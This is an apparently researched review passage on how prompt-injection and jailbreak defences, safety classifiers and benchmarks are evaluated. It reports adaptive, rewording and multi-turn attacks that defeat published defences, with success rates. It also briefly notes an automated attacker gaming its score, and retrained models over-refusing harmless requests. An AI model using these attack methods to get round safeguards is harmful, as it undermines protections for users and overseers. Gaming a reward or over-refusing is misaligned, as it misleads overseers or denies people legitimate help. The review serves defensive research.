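RETA's low attack success rates need an independent test. Its developers ran the evaluation, and three of the six test attackers were trained by reinforcement learning, like the attacker RETA learned from. Attacks designed by hand for each defence broke thirteen image defences in 2020, but the study included none against RETA's reasoning step. The study also left out defences such as CaMeL that restrict the agent's actions from outside the model.

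### Another benchmark and another attacker

*PIArena* tests the effects of changing the test suite and changing the attacker in separate experiments. In the first, Geng and colleagues ran eight defences on four agent suites with fixed attacks. Among these suites, InjecAgent feeds the model prepared tool outputs, AgentDyn adds new environments to AgentDojo, and WASP uses web pages. In the second experiment, they applied fixed attacks to 13 datasets of their own, covering tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, and then used what they call the strategy-based attack, in which an attacker model rewrites the injected text in response to each defence.

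The table gives attack success rates for five of the defences. The "fixed" column shows the average rate for a template that combines several older attacks. SecAlign++ is another name for MetaSecAlign.

| Defence | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP | PIArena datasets, fixed | PIArena datasets, strategy-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% | 72% | 99% |
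| PISanitizer | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 6% | 1% | 37% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% | 12% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 22% | 79% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 21% |

PISanitizer, which removes suspicious text from the data, worked well on three of the suites but made no difference on WASP. Nobody had written WASP's attacks to beat PISanitizer, so this failure shows that its good results elsewhere don't hold for every kind of input. The cause could be tuning to familiar attacks, the difference between web pages and the text it was built for, or the choice of model, since the InjecAgent test used Llama-3.1-8B and the AgentDojo test used GPT-4o. Stronger attacks in WASP are an unlikely explanation, given the undefended rates of 29% to 42%.

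On Geng and colleagues' own datasets, the attack success rate against PISanitizer rose from 4% to 86%. This is a different kind of evidence because the user's tasks and the attacker's goals stayed the same, while the attacker revised the injected text until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The result shows that an automated attacker can find text that beats the defence. As with other adaptive attacks, it doesn't prove that the defence had overfitted.

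A defence can therefore pass one of these tests and fail the other. PIGuard let through no attacks on InjecAgent or WASP, but the strategy-based attack succeeded against it 79% of the time. Testing and training on a wider range of inputs may fix a defence that fails on a new suite. A defence that fails against an adaptive attacker is harder to fix this way, because the attacker can look for inputs that the wider range still leaves out.

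Some of the defences with low attack success rates in the table also greatly reduced utility. PromptArmor's rate on AgentDyn was 1%, but the agent completed only 6% of the user's tasks, compared with 56% without a defence. SecAlign++ completed 7%, though part of that drop may come from the difference between models, because SecAlign++ is a retrained model and not a filter that can be added to GPT-4o. Another detector, Attention Tracker, held the strategy-based attack to 1%, but its average utility on Geng and colleagues' datasets was 15% even without an attack, compared with 74% for the undefended model.

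### A simple filter that saturates the suites

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, asked how sophisticated a defence has to be to get a near-perfect score. Their Sanitizer is a second language model that receives the user's task and each tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. It uses one prompt for every suite and every model. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rates were:

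| Suite | No defence | Sanitizer |
|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

The paper's abstract claims "perfect security" on all four, but the last row contradicts this. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16.3% to Agent Security Bench's scoring, which counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless. The filter also reduced benign utility on AgentDojo from 83% to 74%.

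These results suggest that a defence can reach a near-zero attack success rate without being tuned to the benchmark. A single general prompt was enough, and rates stayed close to zero with older models whose training cutoffs preceded AgentDojo's release, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The filter's designers did, however, know what published injections look like. If such a simple filter reaches 0%, the built-in attack can't show whether a more elaborate defence is any better.

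Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked the Sanitizer and PromptArmor in three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack, the second used seven new templates that rely on deception, and the third used an adaptive attacker with ten rounds of revision. They ran these attacks only on the Slack suite, where Debenedetti and colleagues had found attacks easiest.

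| Defence | Existing attack | Added by new templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the second stage, which uses the same templates against every defence. Unfamiliar text was enough to defeat PromptArmor without an adaptive attacker, although the templates were written with this kind of detector in mind. Against the Sanitizer, the adaptive attacker accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. A single before-and-after comparison, such as CAISI's 11% and 81%, can't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of adaptation.

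The same study found errors in the suites themselves, and not all of them made the defences look better. Agent Security Bench gives the agent the attacker's tools even if the agent didn't select them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the user's task requires, such as the amount of a bill, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attacker. Fixing such cases and some overly strict checks raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

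### Newer suites with familiar attacks

AgentDojo has changed since 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) released *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy that corrects bugs in the tasks, and AgentDojo's maintainers have adopted most of the corrections. The institute also wrote injection tasks for more serious harms, such as running a malicious program or sending out all of a user's cloud files. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 security cases in the version they used, about 50% more than the original 629, so attack success rates from different versions aren't strictly comparable.

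Researchers still rely on AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend their corrected version, AgentDojo-Revised, and advise against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in future evaluations. Other teams have built suites for new settings, including *NetInjectBench* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks.

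AgentDyn, released in February 2026, is the most direct extension of AgentDojo. It adds three environments, for shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 60 user tasks, 28 injection tasks and 560 security cases. The new tasks make it a good test of whether a defence works on unfamiliar tasks. But Geng and colleagues ran it with the same "Important message" attack they used on AgentDojo, so a defence that had learned to recognise that template could still do well.

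New tasks also don't stay unseen for long. Only months after AgentDyn's release, He et al. trained RETA on its three environments and kept the original AgentDojo for testing. This soundly separates training from test data, but it means AgentDyn can no longer serve as a held-out set for RETA.

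## Jailbreak prompt sets and safety classifiers

Like AgentDojo, which combines a list of attackers' goals with a few attack templates, jailbreak tests combine a list of forbidden requests, such as requests for help with fraud, with a list of attacks, which are ways of presenting a request so that the model complies. A defence can overfit to either list. The defended model may refuse the listed requests but comply with similar ones, or resist the listed attacks but fail against new ones.

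### AdvBench and HarmBench

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to test an automatic attack called GCG. AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack on a string succeeds if the model outputs it exactly. An attack on an instruction succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out, and deciding this sometimes takes human judgement.

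The instructions are plain requests, and most models refused them. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 8% and Claude 2 with none. These low rates make the list useful for testing attacks, since nearly every success must be due to the attack. But without attacks, the list is a poor test of a model's refusals, because even in 2023 a better model could score only slightly higher.

AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes several dozen entries that amount to asking how to build a bomb, and one that asks for a music video, which a text model can't make. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity of the instructions, by then 520 in number, and found that 207 remained when near-copies were counted as one. They criticized the repetition within topics, though they thought such datasets generally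 covered enough topics. A model that has learned to refuse one much-repeated request gets credit for it many times.

*HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), has 510 requests. Of these, 200 are plain requests like AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with supporting material, and 110 come with an image. Requests with supporting material are harder to fulfil without a language model. In a small test, one researcher using Google could fulfil 10 of 20 sampled AdvBench requests but none of 20 requests with supporting material.

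For most requests, a judge model decides whether an attack succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 for this. Their judge counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the answer contains code that doesn't work, so the attack success rate measures the attacked model's willingness to comply more than the danger of its answers. They also tested judges on awkward cases, such as an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies, and found that many existing judges were unreliable. Under the word-matching method that earlier studies used, the attack success rate could change by up to 30% depending on how much text the model was allowed to produce.

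HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. This split protects against overfitting to the requests, but it doesn't hold back any attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained their own defence, R2D2, against GCG, which is also one of HarmBench's 18 attack methods. GCG succeeded in 5.9% of test cases against R2D2 and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. R2D2 was more robust than a comparable model under every attack, but by a smaller margin for attacks that worked differently from GCG. Its average on HarmBench therefore depends partly on how many of the 18 attacks resemble the one it was trained against.

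### The same requests in other words

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public set, and had a language model reword them in the past tense. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. By this measure, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. Extra attempts explain only part of the rise, because a single reworded attempt succeeded for 57% of requests. The 88% figure also depends on the judge used to decide whether an attempt worked. With two other judges, it was 65% and 73%.

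R2D2, the defence trained against GCG, did even worse, with the attack success rate rising from 23% to 98%. An older attack that reused GCG prompts made for another model had succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Resistance to a known attack was therefore a poor predictor of how either model would handle a simple rewording.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse reworded versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero. The training carried over to new requests, but the test used the same kind of rewording, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist a different kind. The vulnerability detectors that Risse and Böhme studied had failed when the test used a different kind of change from the training.

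Later models have shown similar weaknesses. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, complied with 78% of the reworded requests, although its answers were often less specific. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, using a different rewording method that removed alarming words. After one rewording, the average attack success rate per request rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on a version of AdvBench without near-duplicates, and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench's plain requests. All ten models now have successors, which may do better.

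Golchin and Wetter conclude that the alarming words triggered the refusals more than the harmful purpose did. This is plausible, but their rewording also changed other things about the requests, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the words. GPT-5.1 reworded the requests and judged the answers. If it made some requests milder, complying with them may have been reasonable. Its instructions as judge were to give a lower rating when an answer no longer served the original purpose, which reduces this problem but relies on the same model to detect it.

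### Human attackers over several turns

A reworded request is still a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which experienced testers held conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, two of which came from the Circuit Breakers project. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes per tester, and human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

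Human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against the Cygnet defence, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because they could not run the automated attacks on Cygnet themselves. They ran six automated attacks on each of the other three defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. The human testers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher.

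The human testers and the software attempted the same requests, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the difference in their results. But the testers could hold a longer conversation and change their approach after a refusal, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn. Two of the automated attacks had a different advantage, because they could use the model's internal workings, which the testers couldn't see.

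The ranking of the defences also changed. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than one of its rivals but did worse against people, so a ranking based on automated attacks could lead a buyer to choose the wrong defence. This doesn't show that the developers tuned their defences to those attacks, and Li and colleagues had deliberately excluded defences optimised against a particular attack. They published 537 of the successful conversations, a fixed set that later developers can now train on.

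### Safety classifiers on newly written prompts

A safety classifier only has to label prompts, so it is easy to score on thousands of them. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) states that Qwen3Guard had the best results on eight of 14 public English benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reported that the 8-billion-parameter version classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones.

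These two accuracy figures come from different mixtures of prompts. About 500 of Young's 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A classifier that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set without any overfitting. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each classifier flagged. The table gives ranges because his figures don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each classifier got right.

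| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

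Qwen3Guard's fall is therefore real, and so are those of the other two classifiers that did well on public prompts. Llama Guard's apparent 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the mixture of prompts. (One of Young's tables lists 100 more harmless prompts than his totals include, so the exact mixture is uncertain.)

The new set is small, but its margin of error of about 8 points is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The difficulty of the new prompts is a bigger problem. Young wrote them himself and acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to succeed. They avoid openly harmful language and often sound like ordinary business or research questions. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a good classifier could reasonably allow.

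Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "Controversial", for borderline cases. *PGuard* (2026) tested the classifier in strict mode, which counts this label as unsafe. In the developers' multilingual tests, F1 for several languages was more than 30 points lower in loose mode than in strict mode. Young describes sorting Qwen3Guard's labelled answers into safe and unsafe. If borderline verdicts counted as safe, the 33.8% understates what a user would get in strict mode.

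Llama Guard flagged about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, which is weak evidence that the new prompts weren't harder for every classifier. But it may have missed the two kinds of prompt for different reasons. Young suspects contamination but concedes that he can't prove it. His result shows that Qwen3Guard's high score on public prompts didn't extend to subtler ones, but not that it would fail on new prompts similar to the public ones.

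Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a better-controlled design. He collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read them. In the standard test, the classifier trains on part of every dataset and is scored on the rest. In Fomin's stricter test, it trains on all but one dataset and is scored on the one left out. He measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the standard test to 0.912 in the stricter one, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

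This comparison largely controls for difficulty, because the prompts come from the same datasets in both tests and only the training changes. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the classifier was trained without it, but on another it fell by only 1.2 points. As with vulnerability detectors, ordinary training was enough to produce these gaps.

One likely cause is that the classifiers learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so for these the source determines the label, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's source correctly 96.6% of the time. But AUC hardly changed when Fomin removed the source-dependent features he had found, so he doesn't claim that those features caused the gap.

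### False alarms

A classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. Fomin found that a public detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. In another of his tests, a Llama model told to act as a security analyst flagged 93% of prompt injections, but also 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so a high detection rate on such emails would be weak evidence that it recognised the injections.

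Harmless prompts chosen for the purpose can also show what a classifier has learned. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors on the NotInject dataset, which consists of harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injections. A detector that passes ordinary harmless prompts but flags these is reacting to the words. If it also misses attacks that avoid such words, a public test set full of those words will overstate its ability both to catch attacks and to recognize harmless prompts.

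Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested their retrained model on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3% of them. The version that had stopped every reworded attack refused 22%, and a version trained on more refusals refused 61%. Some of the improvement against the attack therefore came from refusing more requests on sensitive topics, harmful or not.

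### Secret prompts and regular renewal

Test makers can respond by keeping their prompts secret. The industry consortium MLCommons does this for the official test in its AILuminate benchmark, which Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025) introduced with a large group of contributors. As long as nobody leaks the prompts, developers can't train on them or write rules for particular ones. Preventing leaks takes some care because the contributors include staff at Meta and Google DeepMind, which develop language models. Testing a model through its developer's servers also reveals the prompts to that developer.

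Secret prompts can still resemble public ones. Fomin's classifiers scored an AUC of 0.997 on test prompts they had never seen, because those prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A secret set written by the same people and in the same style as a public practice set could produce an equally flattering score. That score would also provide little evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks unless the test included them. And outsiders can't inspect a secret set for mistakes. Researchers could count AdvBench's near-copies and readers can question Young's example only because the text is public.

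Regular renewal deals with prompts that have leaked or gone out of date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor similarly updated a safety classifier that it put into service in March 2026. Sangfor had trained the classifier mostly on its own examples and partly on samples from public safety benchmarks, so its score on those benchmarks would mean little. By monitoring real traffic from April to June, Sangfor found six kinds of threat that the classifier was missing. Three were unfamiliar ways of wording a request, and three were unfamiliar subjects, such as help with gambling. Sangfor trained a new version after finding each kind.

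Real traffic contains cases that no benchmark author thought of. But Sangfor chose these six because they had got past the classifier, so they can't show how often it fails. Renewing a public test also takes extra work, because test makers have to run older classifiers on each new edition to check whether it is harder.

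## Twelve language-model defences tested again by adaptive attackers

Sangfor learned of new kinds of attack only after they had got past its classifier. Testers can find such weaknesses earlier by attacking a defence themselves and revising the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this method on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already broken many image defences this way.

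They argued that the lessons of that work had been lost. Developers of language-model defences mostly reused fixed lists of old prompts or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

### The defences and the attackers

Three of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds text that an algorithm has optimised to block known jailbreaks. Another three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection.

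Four more defences are separate detectors. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data, and MELON does a hidden second run with a secret prompt.

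Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the defended system's response, selects the most promising attempts, and updates its approach before proposing again. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker was GCG, the attack that AdvBench was introduced to test. They tried it only on RPO and considered such attacks unreliable for language models.
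- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that they trained on the results of its own attempts, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- A search attacker has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another grades them from 1 to 10. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per case.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest.

The team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defence. It checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving the goal. The reinforcement-learning attacker did this against StruQ until the team noticed.

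### Results on the twelve defences

The table gives the main results for the automated attackers. The static rates are for AgentDojo's "Important message" template, except MetaSecAlign's 2%, which its developers reported. Defences tested on other suites have a dash.

| Defence | Suite | Static rate | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | as low as 1% | above 95% |
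| RPO | HarmBench | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Alpaca instructions | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | – | bypassed every time |
| MELON | AgentDojo | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

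The four detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, while MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B. The suites also define success differently. On HarmBench, the attacker must get a harmful answer, while on the Alpaca instructions it only has to make the model print a chosen phrase. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing defences by these rates.

On AgentDojo, the adaptive rate is the share of 80 cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once within its budget. The template is a single fixed text, so part of the rise could come from trying more often. But the median successful search took only 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. A limit of 100 queries would therefore have stopped fewer than half of the successful attacks in any of these three setups.

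### What the undefended models show

Nasr and colleagues also ran the template and the search attack on models with no added defence. These results serve as a control. In each cell below, the first figure is the template's success rate and the second is the search attack's.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 35%, 100% | 5%, 96% |
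| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 28%, 99% | 1%, 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% | 25%, 100% | 4%, 99% |
| PIGuard | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 1%, 61% | 0%, 64% |
| MELON | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% | 23%, 95% | 0%, 84% |

The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it can't show whether a defence helps that model. A developer who tested only on GPT-5 Mini could report a 0% attack success rate for a defence that did nothing.

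The 1% for Spotlighting needs a similar correction. It comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone held the template's success rate to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered that rate only from 30% to 28%, so it was already weak there before the adaptive attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences gave no more robustness than having no defence. The results for three of the four models fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 cases, each rate has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points, so the choice of cases is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of it could still be chance, because they report that results vary widely between runs of the search.

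PIGuard stopped the template attack almost completely and reduced the search attacker's success rate by roughly a third on every model. This is meaningful protection, but far less than the static test suggested. PIGuard also reduced the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. MELON reduced the search attacker's success rate by only 5% to 13%.

### Software against people

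More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. They attacked agents in 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defences were in use. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The contest and the search attack had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. The contestants were clearly stronger as a group, but this compares a single run of a program with a crowd, usually of several hundred people. A typical contestant was not stronger than the search. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

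Success rates per submission were much lower. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That reduction would matter to a company that could block an attacker after a few failures.

The same measure gives an odd result for Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% with it. Marking trusted text seems unlikely to make an agent so much easier to fool. The success rates may instead differ because different people, or the same people with more practice, attacked the two versions.

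### Weak defences and overfitted ones

Nasr and colleagues warn that static datasets are so limited that they create "a high risk of overfitting". In their experiment, low attack success rates on static tests were a poor guide to how the defences would do against a determined attacker. Whether the defences had overfitted is a separate question, and the answer differs between them. Spotlighting's developers, for example, didn't train it on any attack, so weakness explains its failure better than overfitting does.

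Defences trained on known attacks provide more direct evidence of overfitting. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the original model is a natural control. The retraining cut the static template attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attacker's rate only from 100% to 96%.

MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on injection templates in tasks without tools, and its resistance carried over to AgentDojo's template in tasks with tools. Even this case, then, is not quite overfitting as the term applies to other security tools. The search attacker, by contrast, tailored its text to this model. A useful further experiment would be to try the attacks that worked on the original Llama, unchanged, on MetaSecAlign. If they still worked, the training had probably covered too narrow a range of attacks. If they failed, the training had generalised to unfamiliar text, and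 only an attacker who could adapt would get past it.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. It compared two ways of retraining a model on the same pairs of prompts, where each pair had a clean prompt and one with an injection. BCT trains the model to write the same output for both prompts, while ACT trains it to have the same internal activity for both just before it starts to answer.

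On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, static attacks from one suite succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT, reversing the order. Both defences used the same model and training data, so BCT's advantage on familiar attacks came from its training method, and that advantage disappeared under adaptive attack. The adaptive test used a different suite, so the change in tasks may explain some of the reversal. On another model, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted adaptive attacks better, but ordinary performance fell.

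### The attackers' advantages

The automated attackers had information that an outsider might lack. The search attacker saw each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Security researchers usually assume attackers are this well informed, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. But the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed against a deployed product whose defences are hidden.

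Full knowledge of the defence raised the search attacker's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%, so most of the attacker's success didn't depend on that knowledge.

The choice of defences also limits the conclusion that "none of the 12 defenses" was robust. Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques, but they left out the defences most likely to survive, such as CaMeL and AgentDojo's tool filter. In most of the 80 cases, an attack on such a design was bound to fail because the agent makes its plan before it reads the injected text. Nasr and colleagues point out that these designs suit only some tasks and therefore reduce utility.

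It is less clear whether such designs would survive a determined attacker on other tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for attacking CaMeL and Progent, a tool that checks an agent's actions against a policy. The protocol includes attempts to persuade the user to approve a harmful action and to forge the labels that mark where data came from. The paper describes the outcome as still unknown.

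### Eight earlier defences

Seven months before Nasr and colleagues' paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested eight prompt-injection defences in the same way, using 100 cases from InjecAgent. The eight included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing and retraining. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence, on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

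Against ordinary attacks, retraining looked best on Vicuna-7B, where it lowered their success rate from 56% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues had retrained the model on InjecAgent attacks that it already resisted, so the 12% may partly reflect training on the same suite. The effect of adaptation is clearer for one of the detectors, which flagged 61% of the original attacks. After Zhan and colleagues optimised the text against it, it flagged 1% of the attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

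These attackers had full access to the inner workings of both the agent and the defence, which few real attackers would have. The main comparison also lacks a control that Nasr and colleagues later included, an adaptive attack on an undefended agent. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary attacks had succeeded in only 9% of cases without a defence, so a success rate above 50% with a defence mainly shows how much stronger the adaptive attacks were, and doesn't show whether the defences helped at all.

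### A filter that held

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported a defence that an adaptive attacker failed to break (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). They put three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them through conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and defender. The attacker made ten attempts per round, for up to 500 rounds, against nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

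All five single defences that tried to control what the model read or how it behaved broke within 300 rounds. A filter on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, and written security rules lasted 49. Placing the rules both before and after the user's message lasted longest, at 277 rounds. With this defence, the model leaked only fragments of its instructions in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made the defence look much safer than it was.

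The two configurations with an output filter never leaked. This filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues ran each configuration three more times and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the figure may apply to each configuration.)

The finding of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers detected leaks in nearly the same way as the filter did, by looking for exact pieces of the secret text. If the model had disguised a secret by encoding it or spelling it out, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen.

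Their claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is also overstated. One configuration combined every defence except the output filter. In 5,000 attacks it leaked 23 times, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30. The attacker obtained the assistant's name or a few phrases from its instructions, but none of the secrets.

The task suits an output filter unusually well because the developer knows exactly which strings must not appear. Nobody can write a similar list for an agent that sends emails or payments, because the same action may be harmful in one situation and what the user wants in another. Swept AI, the company behind most of the research, sells security testing and recommends its own product in the paper. The result still supports the narrower claim that code outside the model can enforce a rule that an attacker's prompts can't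 override, if someone can state the rule exactly.

### Adaptive tests in developers' system cards

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests, now give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that prompt-injection robustness improved more than any other part of its agent safety tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The best result for another company's model was 16.5% within 15 attempts, for Meta's Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in a separate test of browser agents with 129 scenarios.

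Fifteen attempts is far fewer than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed, and results for earlier models show that the number of attempts can greatly affect the success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with 200 attempts and extra safeguards. A single success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts and the setting.

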